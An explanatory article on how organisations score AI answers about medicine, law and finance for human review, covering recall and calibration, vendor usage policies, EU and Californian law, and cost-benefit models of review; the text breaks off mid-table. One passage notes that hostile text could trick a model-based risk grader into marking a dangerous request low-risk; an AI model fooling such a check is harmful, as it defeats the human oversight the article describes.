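# Sending AI answers on medical, legal and financial matters to human reviewers: how sensitivity is scored and whether the scores track risk

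## How an AI answer reaches a human reviewer

Human review of AI answers means holding back some of an AI system's answers until a person has checked them. Organisations use it where a wrong answer could damage someone's health, legal position or savings. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. A hospital may use one to draft replies to patients, a law firm to draft advice to clients, and a bank to answer questions about loans.

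Few organisations have the staff to check every AI answer, so they need a way to choose which ones to review. They usually use a sensitivity score, a label or number that indicates how much care an answer needs, given its subject and possible consequences. A routing rule then turns the score into an action: release the answer, hold it for review, or refuse to give one.

### One reply about a dose

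Suppose an 82-year-old woman takes apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, and a cardiologist cut her dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg two weeks ago. She writes to her clinic through its website that she forgot this morning's 5 mg tablet, and asks whether she should take two tonight. The clinic's model drafts a reply advising her to take one 5 mg tablet now, go back to her usual times and never double the dose. This is the standard advice for a missed dose, but the draft repeats the old dose from her message.

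The software first classifies the message by topic. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford through a five-week pilot in the summer of 2023. One model sorted each message into general, results, medications or paperwork. The category determined the instructions for a stronger model, GPT-4, which drafted the reply from the patient's message, selected fields of the patient's record and the last clinic note. The draft could easily omit a dose change that appears only in another department's note.

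Next comes the score. A rule might add points for a blood thinner, for a number followed by "mg" and for a patient over 80, or a second model might read the draft and grade it. Say the apixaban reply gets 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the clinic releases anything under 0.3 and holds the rest. The reply waits. Amazon's cloud-computing business recommends fixed rules for this step in AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, with a language model's verdict as an optional extra. Its reason is that a hostile text could trick a model into marking a dangerous request as low-risk. (The guidance concerns AI agents that carry out operations, such as payments, but the problem carries over to answers.)

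Some rules require a human whatever the score. Utah lets a few companies test AI systems that renew existing prescriptions, but according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed physician must make any change of dose, however simple the case looks. AI providers' policies also require human review for whole subjects. Stanford's pilot needed no threshold because a clinician reviewed every draft before it reached the patient.

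A held reply goes to a designated reviewer, the person or role that must approve that class of answers. A qualified reviewer has the training, and the licence where the law requires one, to judge them. A clinic that designates whoever is on shift can easily end up with a reviewer who isn't qualified to judge an answer about blood thinners. At Stanford, pharmacists in primary care started from the AI draft in 44% of the replies where they had one, compared with 15% for physicians and advanced practice clinicians. But there were only eight pharmacists, and they may have received messages that suited the drafts better.

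The reviewer may also be unavailable. AWS recommends a time limit, a backup reviewer and, if nobody responds, a safe default, which is typically to block the operation. Blocking works for a bank transfer, but a patient who asks what medicine to take tonight will act whether or not the clinic replies, and may well take a dose nobody has checked.

The reviewer can approve the draft, edit it or reject it. In practice, editing is the most common choice. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch hospital study of 919 replies by 100 clinicians, reports that they started from the draft in 58% of cases and from a blank page in the rest. Of the replies that started from the draft, 43% kept more than a tenth of its text, or about a quarter of all replies. In one exchange, the draft advised a patient recovering from norovirus to wait three weeks before sending in a stool sample. The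 clinician changed this to four weeks and added what would happen if the test value came back high. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found the same pattern across live pilots, with low use of drafts and edits to nearly all of them. These findings don't measure how often the drafts were wrong, since clinicians also discard text because of its tone or length.

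In the apixaban case, a careful pharmacist would check the current prescription, change 5 mg to 2.5 mg and send the reply. The system would then record who reviewed the reply, when, and what they decided. These records are often the only evidence of whether the score and the reviewer helped.

### Four things that "sensitive" can mean

People may call the apixaban reply sensitive because of its subject matter, medication, or because of its severity, meaning how much harm would follow if the answer were wrong and someone acted on it. They also use the word for error probability, the chance that a given answer is wrong, and for the model's uncertainty, based on the confidence level given in its answer or one that engineers calculate from its output. A score can track any one of these without tracking the others.

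The subject category of an answer can easily fail to reflect how much harm a mistake would cause. A reply about a pharmacy's opening hours may be filed under medications, although an error would at worst cause a wasted trip. A wrong answer about mixing bleach with another cleaner can put someone in hospital, but the question is filed under housekeeping.

An answer can also be high in severity but low in error probability, or the reverse. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can kill them. A wrong answer about the schedule is therefore about as severe as an error can be, but a good model will seldom give one because texts about the drug usually include the warning. The same model may well be wrong about the year an obscure tablet came on the market, but that error would harm nobody.

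Researchers who grade medical answers rate the severity of harm separately from its likelihood or from whether the answer is sound. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) asks graders to rate how severe a consequence would be if it occurred and to ignore how likely it is. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) uses one scale for whether a clinical decision is defensible and another for its potential harm, so a decision can be rated unacceptable but not harmful. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), experienced clinicians graded deliberately wrong next steps using the World Health Organization's five classes, from no harm to death.

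*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on mental health chatbots, places lethal dosages at the worst of five severity levels and rates the likelihood of harm on a separate five-level scale. The likelihood scale measures the probability that a user will act on the harmful content, which is above 80% for a direct, urgent instruction with no alternatives and lower if the answer is hedged. This probability is useful, but it is different from the chance that the answer is wrong.

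The model's own uncertainty can be an unreliable substitute for error probability, though it is the most tempting one because it takes almost no effort to collect. In the apixaban draft, nothing in the model's input contradicted the 5 mg figure, so the model could report 95% confidence in twice the correct dose. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and Islam (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested this kind of failure on MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions. As they made the clinical picture more uncertain, accuracy fell and the models' confidence did not track it, so confident errors became more common. Exam questions are very different from patients' messages, but missing information is at least as common in those messages.

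Risk combines two of the four. It is the probability of error multiplied by severity, which gives the expected harm. Suppose one answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and would do 100 units of harm if wrong, while another has a 1 in 10 chance and would do 1 unit. Both carry a risk of 0.1. But the first answer would score 100 times higher than the second on severity alone, and 100 times lower on error probability alone.

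"Sensitivity" also has a statistical meaning, which in medical testing is the share of sick people whom a test detects. Computer scientists call the same measure recall, the term used from here on.

### Recall, precision, calibration and the ROC curve

In an invented example, a clinic's model writes 1,000 answers, and the score gives each one an estimated probability of error. Experts then check all of them and find 50 wrong.

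| Score band | Stated error probability | Answers | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Middle | 10% | 200 | 12 | 188 |
| Low | 0.5% | 700 | 8 | 692 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

Recall is the share of wrong or harmful answers that the score flags. If the clinic holds only the high band, it catches 30 of the 50 wrong answers, a recall of 60%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong or harmful, here 30 of 100, or 30%. That is about six times the precision of picking 100 answers at random, which would turn up about five wrong ones.

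Lowering the threshold to include the middle band raises recall to 84% (42 of 50) and cuts precision to 14% (42 of 300). Reviewers then read about six correct answers for every wrong one. No threshold in this table gives both high recall and high precision, which is normal when errors are rare.

A score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In the high band, the stated probability of error is 30%, and 30% of the answers are wrong. In the middle band, the stated probability is 10% but only 6% are wrong, which wastes some reviewing time. The low band is the worrying one because its wrong answers go to patients. A stated probability of 0.5% would mean three or four wrong answers among 700, but there are eight.

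The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate, which is the share of right answers flagged by mistake, at every threshold. For this table, it passes through 60% recall at a 7% false alarm rate and 84% recall at 27%. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Counted this way, the pairs in the table give 39,650 out of 47,500, or 0.83.

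An area of 0.83, which would look respectable in a paper, depends only on how the answers are ranked. Halving every stated probability would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration of the high band. The area also treats all errors alike. If five of the 50 wrong answers could kill someone and all five sit in the low band, the clinic's recall at the lower threshold is still 84% for wrong answers overall, but zero for those five.

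In Utah's prescription pilot, an AI system from a company called Doctronic either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months. The system escalated 28% of cases, and physicians thought the escalation appropriate in 69% of those. It recommended renewal in the other 72%, and in 9% of those the physician wanted more information first. If every case where the physician saw a need for human attention should have been escalated, a rough calculation gives a precision of 69% and a recall of about 75%. These figures rest on physicians' opinions, which they formed on information the AI system had gathered, and provide little evidence about harm. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*,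 Doctronic itself rated the disagreements reported up to then, from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

### Before release, after release, or on request

In prior review, a person checks an answer before it is released, so this is the only kind of review that can keep a wrong dose from the patient. In sampled later review, someone checks a fraction of the answers after people have received them. In review on request, the patient or another professional asks for a human to check an answer.

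The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) uses all of them in sequence. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one. The state has since tightened the first step by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medications before that group can advance, presumably because 250 uneventful renewals of a cholesterol drug are little evidence that renewals of blood thinners are safe. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a newer refill pilot, by a company called August AI, that also moves from prior to later review.

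A 10% sample of the 1,000 answers in the table would contain about five of the 50 wrong ones. That is enough to suggest an error rate of around 5%, but any single dangerous answer has a 90% chance of being left out, and even a sampled one is reviewed only after the patient has read it. Calculating recall also requires sampling some answers from the low band, because a clinic that reviews only flagged answers would miss the eight wrong ones there.

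When answers are reviewed only on request, the user has to suspect a mistake first. The woman who asked about apixaban has no reason to doubt a reply that repeats the dose she wrote, but a pharmacist who can see the new prescription might.

Reviewing every answer before it is sent would avoid most of these gaps, but review capacity, the number of answers reviewers can check in a given time, is limited. Garcia and colleagues found that clinicians with access to drafts took an average of 268 seconds from viewing a message to sending the reply, which was not significantly different from before. At that pace, one clinician would need about seven and a half hours for the high band of the table, 22 hours for the high and middle bands together, and 74 hours for all 1,000 answers. Checking a finished draft should be quicker than answering a message, but reading the draft also takes time. *A systematic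 review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which access to drafts increased reading time and did not change reply time.

Extra reviewers are hard to find where demand for AI is highest. Doctronic told Utah in its proposal that all but five of the state's counties lack primary care physicians in at least part of their area. Software testers are also short of expert reviewers, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests using automatic checks to flag unusual outputs so that experts can focus on the most informative cases. In many organisations, the threshold for review therefore probably reflects how many answers staff can review, and only loosely how much risk anyone finds acceptable. It would be better to set the threshold by weighing the cost of each review against the harm it prevents.

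Sending more answers to reviewers can also make the reviews less careful. AWS warns that sending everything to humans produces rubber-stamp approvals, although it offers no data. *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a University of Kent blog post, describes a hypothetical staff member who has dozens of cases waiting and can approve, edit or refer each one. Approving is the quickest option. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A tired pharmacist could open the apixaban reply, see sound advice about missed doses, and approve the 5 mg dose without checking it.

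Scoring misses some wrong answers, and reviewers miss some of the rest. If the clinic holds the 300 answers in the upper two bands, 42 of the 50 wrong ones reach a reviewer. If reviewers notice 60% of those errors, they stop about 25. The other 25 or so wrong answers go out, most of them with a reviewer's approval. Any such system therefore needs to be checked for both whether harmful answers score high enough to be held and whether reviewers then stop them.

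## What written rules count as sensitive, and whom they require to review

The simplest sensitivity score records only whether a use is on a list. AI companies publish such lists in their usage policies, which customers accept when they use a model, and legislators write similar lists into law. A clinic or bank that builds a finer score still has to start from these lists, because an answer that falls under one may need a human reviewer no matter how low it scores.

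### Anthropic's eleven high-risk areas

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one of the more detailed lists. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026 and binds everyone who uses Claude, including through another company's product. The policy's review requirement applies to recommendations in eleven areas.

| Area | What puts a recommendation on the list |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising a person on their rights or on a specific legal matter; preparing documents for them to sign or file |
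| Medical | Diagnosis; starting, stopping or changing a treatment, including the dose; reading a person's symptoms or test results |
| Finance | Personal recommendations on specific investments; advice on a person's own taxes; preparing their tax return |
| Credit | Granting, refusing or setting the terms of a loan; scoring creditworthiness for that purpose |
| Insurance | Underwriting, pricing, claims, coverage and cancellation |
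| Housing | Deciding on or ranking applications to rent or buy; ending a tenancy; eviction and foreclosure |
| Employment | Screening, hiring and promotion; setting shifts and pay; evaluating or disciplining workers |
| Education and credentials | Admissions; grading exams that decide admission, graduation or a licence; findings of misconduct |
| Healthcare access | Priority in triage or on a waiting list; eligibility for treatment |
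| Public benefits and services | Eligibility for a benefit, its amount, and its suspension |
| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil, administrative and arbitration cases; immigration, asylum and citizenship |

The legal, medical and finance entries mostly concern advice people might act on, while the other eight concern an organisation's decisions about a person. Criminal justice is missing because Anthropic bans the use of Claude for such decisions. The policy therefore contains all three outcomes of a routing rule (release, hold and refuse).

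Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" any recommendation covered by the list before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it as a decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one for the underlying activity. The policy doesn't define "meaningfully", set a minimum review time or specify what the reviewer should look at besides the output, so a pharmacist who reads the apixaban reply carefully but never opens the patient's current prescription could claim to have complied.

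The customer must also clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or whom the decision is about, that AI helped produce it, but needn't name Claude. This matters because a patient who knows that a model drafted the reply has at least some reason to ask for a human check.

Anthropic narrows the list considerably by exempting general information not applied to the individual's circumstances, wellness content such as sleep advice, and internal drafts that aren't the final recommendation. It also exempts help with understanding advice that a qualified person has already given, provided the model adds no new recommendation. A model may also carry out a human's decision or apply a fixed formula that requires no judgment about the individual.

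The apixaban reply is hard to classify under these exclusions. "Never double the dose" is general information. "Take one 5 mg tablet now" is a new recommendation, and a wrong one, because the cardiologist had cut the dose to 2.5 mg. Without that fact, which the software lacked, the sentence could pass as a restatement of the prescription and be left off the list. A clinic would have to check the prescription before it could apply the exclusion safely, and by then it would have done most of the review.

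Anthropic also waives human review for four kinds of decision if they are wholly favourable to the individual and the law permits it: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. This is probably because refusals do most of the harm, and making people wait for good news does some harm too. That reasoning seems right for most cases but is weakest for benefits, since many agencies reclaim overpayments and a mistaken award can turn into a debt. Loans aren't among the four, presumably because an approved loan can ruin a borrower who can't repay it.

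### From one sentence to eleven areas

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) originally required a qualified professional to check content only when a business gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice. It put automated decisions about loans, jobs and housing on a separate list of prohibited uses.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) replaced the prohibition on those decisions with review. It named seven broad categories: legal, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and media content that a business generates and publishes automatically. It required review only for advice, recommendations or subjective decisions that directly affected individuals, and encouraged it for the rest. In *Updating our usage policy*, Anthropic explained that some decisions may have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise.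 These reasons concern the stakes and who is able to judge, not how often Claude gets such questions wrong.

A year later, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published on 15 August 2025 and effective a month later, limited the requirements to consumer-facing outputs and exempted dealings between businesses. If an accounting firm used Claude to write a tax memo, the policy then required review if the memo was for a private client, but not if it was for a company. The error probability is the same in both cases, but the clients differ in how well they can spot a mistake and how much it would harm them.

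Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts the November 2026 text of Anthropic's Usage Policy as the fifth version and notes that automated media content is no longer on the high-risk list. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, reports that the company says the high-risk duties themselves are unchanged.

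The clause in force earlier in 2026 called for "a qualified professional in that field", according to *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The new definition looks looser because it accepts anyone with suitable training or experience unless the law demands a licence. But the reviewer must now also have the authority to change the output, which the old clause didn't mention.

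The 2026 policy also clears up an ambiguity in the term "consumer-facing". A company's internal tool for ranking job applicants directly affects individuals even though consumers never see its output, and it is now plainly on the list.

The policy has also shifted responsibility for the accuracy of what is delivered from "your business", which held it in 2023 and 2024, to the qualified person. A staff pharmacist with dozens of replies waiting might reasonably object, since the clinic sets the workload. But this is a term in a contract between Anthropic and its customers, and the law and professional regulators decide who is liable to an injured patient.

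### OpenAI's licence test

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, relies on licensing law to define some of the uses it treats as sensitive. Its *Usage policies* (effective 20 November 2026) prohibit building or offering AI tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". A separate rule prohibits automating high-stakes actions without human review in twelve areas, including medicine, law, credit, insurance, housing and migration.

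An earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license". Read literally, this could apply to a tenant asking ChatGPT about her own lease. The new wording targets people who make tools for others. OpenAI has also widened its rule on automation. The October 2025 text, as quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *GenAI tools are making it trickier to navigate the line*, covered high-stakes "decisions". The new text adds transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person.

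With a licence test, OpenAI doesn't have to decide for itself what is dangerous, because legislators have already done so, profession by profession. But they did it at different times and for different reasons, including to protect licence holders' incomes, so licensing requirements are an unreliable guide to how severe the harm could be. Most American states, for example, let anyone prepare tax returns for money without a licence. A tool that tells people what to deduct may therefore fall outside OpenAI's rule in those states, whereas Anthropic explicitly lists advice on a person's own taxes.

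OpenAI is also much vaguer about the reviewer. "Appropriate involvement" could mean that a lawyer reads every answer before release, or that she approved the templates once and samples the output every month. The rule on high-stakes actions requires a human but doesn't specify any training.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such clauses as a way for the makers of language models to protect themselves against claims by shifting liability to users. An entry on these lists may therefore reflect the company's legal exposure as much as anyone's estimate of harm. The lists can still be sound, because the answers most likely to get a company sued are often those most likely to hurt someone.

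### Laws on decisions about people

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classifies whole AI systems as high-risk based on the purpose their makers intend. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Essential services include credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, eligibility for public benefits and the triage of emergency patients.

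Annex III of the EU AI Act omits much of what Anthropic calls high-risk. It covers AI that helps a judge or an arbitrator apply the law to a case, but not AI that tells a tenant what the law means for her, and it doesn't mention investment advice. Medical software can come under the Act by another route, if it is a medical device that an outside body must certify. Whether a program for drafting replies to patients is such a device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. The Act also has an exemption for systems that only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, much like Anthropic's exclusion for internal drafts, but systems that profile people don't qualify.

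Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to enable human overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about people, the organisation must tell those people that it is being used.

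None of these duties requires a person to review each output before it is used, although the Act does generally require two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. A lender could let a model decide thousands of applications while a trained employee monitors the results, and still argue that it satisfies Article 14. The duties were originally due in August 2026, but for the uses in Annex III they now apply only from December 2027, so nobody can yet know how regulators will read them.

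Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018, covers individual decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome, so human review happens on request.

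Whether the rule applies then depends on what "solely" means, for example whether processing is still solely automated if an employee clicks "approve" on each decision. Europe's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it merely supplied a number and its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding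 whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the agency would have no decision to justify and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all applications for consumer loans. The judgment doesn't give a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, but under its reasoning the reviewer's actual behaviour matters. If a loan officer sees 200 low scores in a year and approves only two of those applicants, the score probably counts as the decision, even though a human formally made each one. A low rate of disagreement doesn't prove carelessness, though, because a diligent officer would also rarely overrule a very accurate score.

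The SCHUFA judgment concerns a score that rates a person, so it won't usually apply directly to a sensitivity score, which rates an answer. It might apply if the sensitivity score in effect determined something important for someone, for instance if a high score regularly delayed an urgent benefit payment by weeks.

California has the clearest definition of what a human reviewer has to do. The California Privacy Protection Agency's 2025 regulations govern technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that use it must comply from January 2027, by giving people notice and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out. A technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to decide without human involvement, and involvement has three parts. The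 reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision

Of these requirements, the one to look at other relevant information would protect the woman on apixaban, because the pharmacist would then check her current prescription. California's rule wouldn't apply to her clinic's reply, because the reply neither provides nor denies a healthcare service, but a clinic could sensibly adopt the same standard.

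Human involvement also has a different legal effect under these laws than under Anthropic's policy. In California it takes a business outside the rules on automated decisions altogether, and under the GDPR it takes a decision outside Article 22. Companies therefore benefit under both laws from being able to show that a human was involved, which explains why the drafters took such care to rule out nominal involvement.

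### Three hard cases

Suppose a state's law requires landlords to give 60 days' notice to tenants who have lived somewhere for at least a year. One tenant asks a chatbot how much notice landlords must give. Another writes that she has been in her flat for 14 months, has received 30 days' notice, and wants to know whether she has to leave. Anthropic treats an answer to the first question as only explaining the law, but an answer to the second as advising an individual on her rights, which requires a qualified reviewer. Under OpenAI's policy, the second answer is certainly tailored, and whether it requires a licence depends on how the state defines the practice of law. The EU and Californian rules cover software that landlords use to choose tenants, which neither question involves.

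Suppose the model has wrongly learned that the notice period is always 30 days. The second tenant reads that she must leave, and she packs. The other tenant may also have a 30-day notice, conclude from the general answer that it is valid, and pack too. The two errors are equally likely, because they come from the same mistake, and equally severe. The distinction between information and advice depends on how directly a person is likely to rely on the answer. That is reasonable to consider, but these two tenants differ little in how directly they rely on the answers.

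Chatbots make the boundary harder to apply because they ask follow-up questions. A conversation can move from the general rule to the tenant's own letter by the fourth message, so software that scores only the opening question would miss the change. An interviewee in Canadian Lawyer argues that the boundary was already difficult before modern AI, and that current systems create a need for much clearer frameworks for what counts as practising law, whether by a person or a machine.

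Suppose a homeowner claims $9,000 for storm damage. If the insurer's model recommends paying all of it, Anthropic's policy allows the payment without human review. If the model recommends $7,500, a qualified person must review the claim first, because the policy expressly excludes partial approvals and reduced amounts from this exemption. This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers, since the insurer loses money when it overpays and has every reason to look for those mistakes, while a claimant who is underpaid may not know how to challenge the decision.

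But the homeowner's policy might also cover $2,000 of hotel bills that she didn't know she could claim. Paying the $9,000 would then meet her claim in full but leave her with less than she was owed, and the text doesn't make clear whether that is "wholly favorable". A system that compares only the claim with the payment would release it, and she would probably never find out about the other $2,000.

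The laws treat an insurance claim for storm damage differently. Article 22 of the GDPR has no exemption for favourable decisions, so it could apply when a payout is cut without human review, if the loss is significant enough. Annex III of the AI Act covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not storm damage claims. California's list of significant decisions doesn't name insurance, which the state's privacy agency removed from an earlier draft.

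Suppose an associate at a law firm asks a model for a memo on whether a client can break her lease. The memo is exempt from Anthropic's review requirement because it is internal research. A colleague later copies three paragraphs from it into an email to the client. The unchanged text is now legal advice to an individual, so a qualified person should have reviewed it before it was sent.

If the firm's software scores an answer when the model writes it, it will have labelled this one safe to release, which was correct at the time. To catch the email, the firm would need to check outgoing text or mark the memo as unreviewed in a way that remains when the text is copied. The client must also be told that AI was involved, and the colleague who sends the email may not know this.

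### Errors on and off the list

In the earlier invented example, 50 of the clinic's 1,000 answers were wrong. Suppose 600 of the answers advise individual patients on treatment and contain 45 of the errors, while the other 400 are general information and administration. A rule that holds everything on Anthropic's list would have a recall of 90%, higher than the numerical score's at either threshold, but a precision of only 7.5%. Reviewers would need about 45 hours at 268 seconds per answer, and five wrong answers would still go out because their subjects are not on the list.

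The clinic can't tune such a rule, because a list has no threshold to raise when the reviewers fall behind. If a better model made half as many errors, the clinic would still hold the same 600 answers, and the rule's precision would fall by half. The policies and laws contain no error rates, so they can't be used to work out whether the errors caught justify the reviewers' time. They reflect a judgment that mistakes in these areas would hurt people and that people tend to rely on what they are told there.

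A list based on judgment is still useful because a clinic can apply it on its first day, before it has any data on errors, and patients and regulators can see in advance which answers a human will check. If mistakes could be fatal and nobody has measured how often they happen, holding every answer on the list for review is a reasonable start. Software developers also use these lists to build automatic classifiers, which add their own errors in deciding which answers the list covers.

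A written requirement is also poor evidence that reviews happen. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's policy gives figures on how many customers have a qualified reviewer or how often those reviewers change an answer. Anthropic monitors the use of its models, and Rijo notes that it may now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the previous text required it to learn of one. But a pharmacist's review happens in the clinic's own software after the model has finished, so Anthropic can seldom see it.

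The clinic's records would provide better evidence. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a log shows 200 approvals in ten minutes, the reviewer spent an average of three seconds on each, and no inspector would call that meaningful review. Slower approvals are harder to judge from the click on "approve" alone, so the clinic would also need to log whether the reviewer opened the patient's current prescription.

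## Theory and simulation: which answers to review, and who should review them

Whether a review is worth a pharmacist's time depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, how likely the reviewer is to correct it, and how much the review costs. A short rule from decision theory combines these four quantities, and most research on routing cases to people examines what happens when one of them varies.

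### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an answer has an error probability p and a severity s, expressed as the loss if it is wrong. A clinic that releases the answer unchecked has an expected loss of p × s. If a reviewer checks it first and corrects an error with probability c, the expected loss falls to p × s × (1 − c), but the clinic also pays the cost of the review, k. The review therefore gains p × s × c − k, and it is worthwhile when

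p × s × c > k

In an invented example, reviewers correct half of the errors in the answers they review (c = 0.5), and each review costs 5 units. A hospital's AI assistant has written three answers. One explains in general terms how statins lower cholesterol. Another changes a drug dose for a patient with kidney disease, whose body may clear the drug too slowly. The third is a spreadsheet formula for overtime pay. The first two are labeled "medical", and the formula has no label.

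| Answer | Error probability | Loss if wrong | Risk | Loss a review prevents | Net benefit of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statin explanation | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Dose change in kidney disease | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| Payroll formula | 0.10 | 300 | 30 | 15 | 10 |

Reviewing every answer labelled medical gains the hospital 15.5 units, while choosing answers by expected benefit leads it to review the dose change and the payroll formula, for a gain of 30. Reviewers check two answers either way.

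These estimates needn't be precise. With c at 0.5 and k at 5, a review is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 10. The dose change's risk would still be above 10 if its error probability were 2% instead of 5%, and so would the payroll formula's at 4% instead of 10%. The statin explanation's risk would have to be more than ten times the estimate to reach that threshold.

The rule depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful for AI answers. Losses and costs must be in the same unit and possible to add together, so someone has to assign a value to both a damaged kidney and ten minutes of a pharmacist's time. The error probabilities must be calibrated. For automatic scores, benchmark tests can check this. The loss must be an average over all possible outcomes, including those where the user ignores the advice.

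A correction must also remove the whole loss, and waiting for it must do no harm. If patients act before a held reply arrives, k must include the harm from the delay and can then be far higher than the reviewer's wages.

Another assumption is that reviewers never make a correct answer wrong. Suppose they introduce errors into 1% of the correct answers they see, and these errors cause the same loss as any other. The benefit of reviewing the dose change then drops from 20 to 10.5. For the statin explanation, a review would prevent an expected loss of 0.5 and add one of 0.99, so it would do more harm than good even if it cost nothing.

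The rule also assumes that c does not depend on workload. If the hospital adds the statin explanation to the queue, and the extra reading lowers c from 0.5 to 0.4 for all three answers, the total gain falls from 30 to 17.4. Most of that drop comes from worse reviews of the other two answers. Only experiments with real reviewers can measure c, and the 0.5 here is illustrative.

Finally, the hospital must have enough reviewers to carry out every review that has a net benefit. If it can check only one answer, it should check the dose change and release the payroll formula unchecked. A second review would then have a net benefit of 10 units, which is useful to know when deciding whether to hire.

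### When some errors are easier to fix than others

If c and k are the same for every answer, ranking answers by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, studied what happens when reviewers can fix some errors more easily than others. They score each answer as

review value = r × c × h / q

Here r is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong, h is the severity of the error and q is the cost of the review. Their c measures how directly the available evidence allows a correction. It is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for whether the evidence contains what the correction needs and one for whether there is a single clear way to make the correction. A wrong figure that a cited table contradicts gets 1 for both. An answer that overstates how widely a finding applies gets 0.3 for both, so its c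 is 0.09.

The formula divides by the cost of the review, whereas the basic rule subtracts it. Division suits cases where reviewing time is fixed and the task is to decide which answers to review first, but it can go wrong when some reviews take longer than others. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes. One answer takes six minutes to review and prevents a loss of 13, and two others take five minutes each and prevent losses of 10 each. The first has the highest value per minute, but choosing it leaves too little time for either of the others, so the reviewer prevents a loss of 13 instead of 20. Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that their score measures expected benefit only if the probabilities are calibrated, the values of c and h are true quantities rather than ranks, and losses can be added together. They don't claim that any real system meets these conditions.

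To test the formula, the researchers built 720 answers from 120 facts in two public datasets. TAT-QA has questions about tables and text in financial reports, and SciFact has scientific claims with evidence for or against them. The researchers planted errors of five kinds in half of the answers. The correct answers match the wrong ones in style, so a ranking can't succeed just by picking out odd phrasing. They set c and h by hand for each kind of error, and gave every review the same cost.

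| Planted error | Assumed c | Assumed severity | Repairable under the benchmark's rules | Left unreviewed by review-value ranking (one run) |
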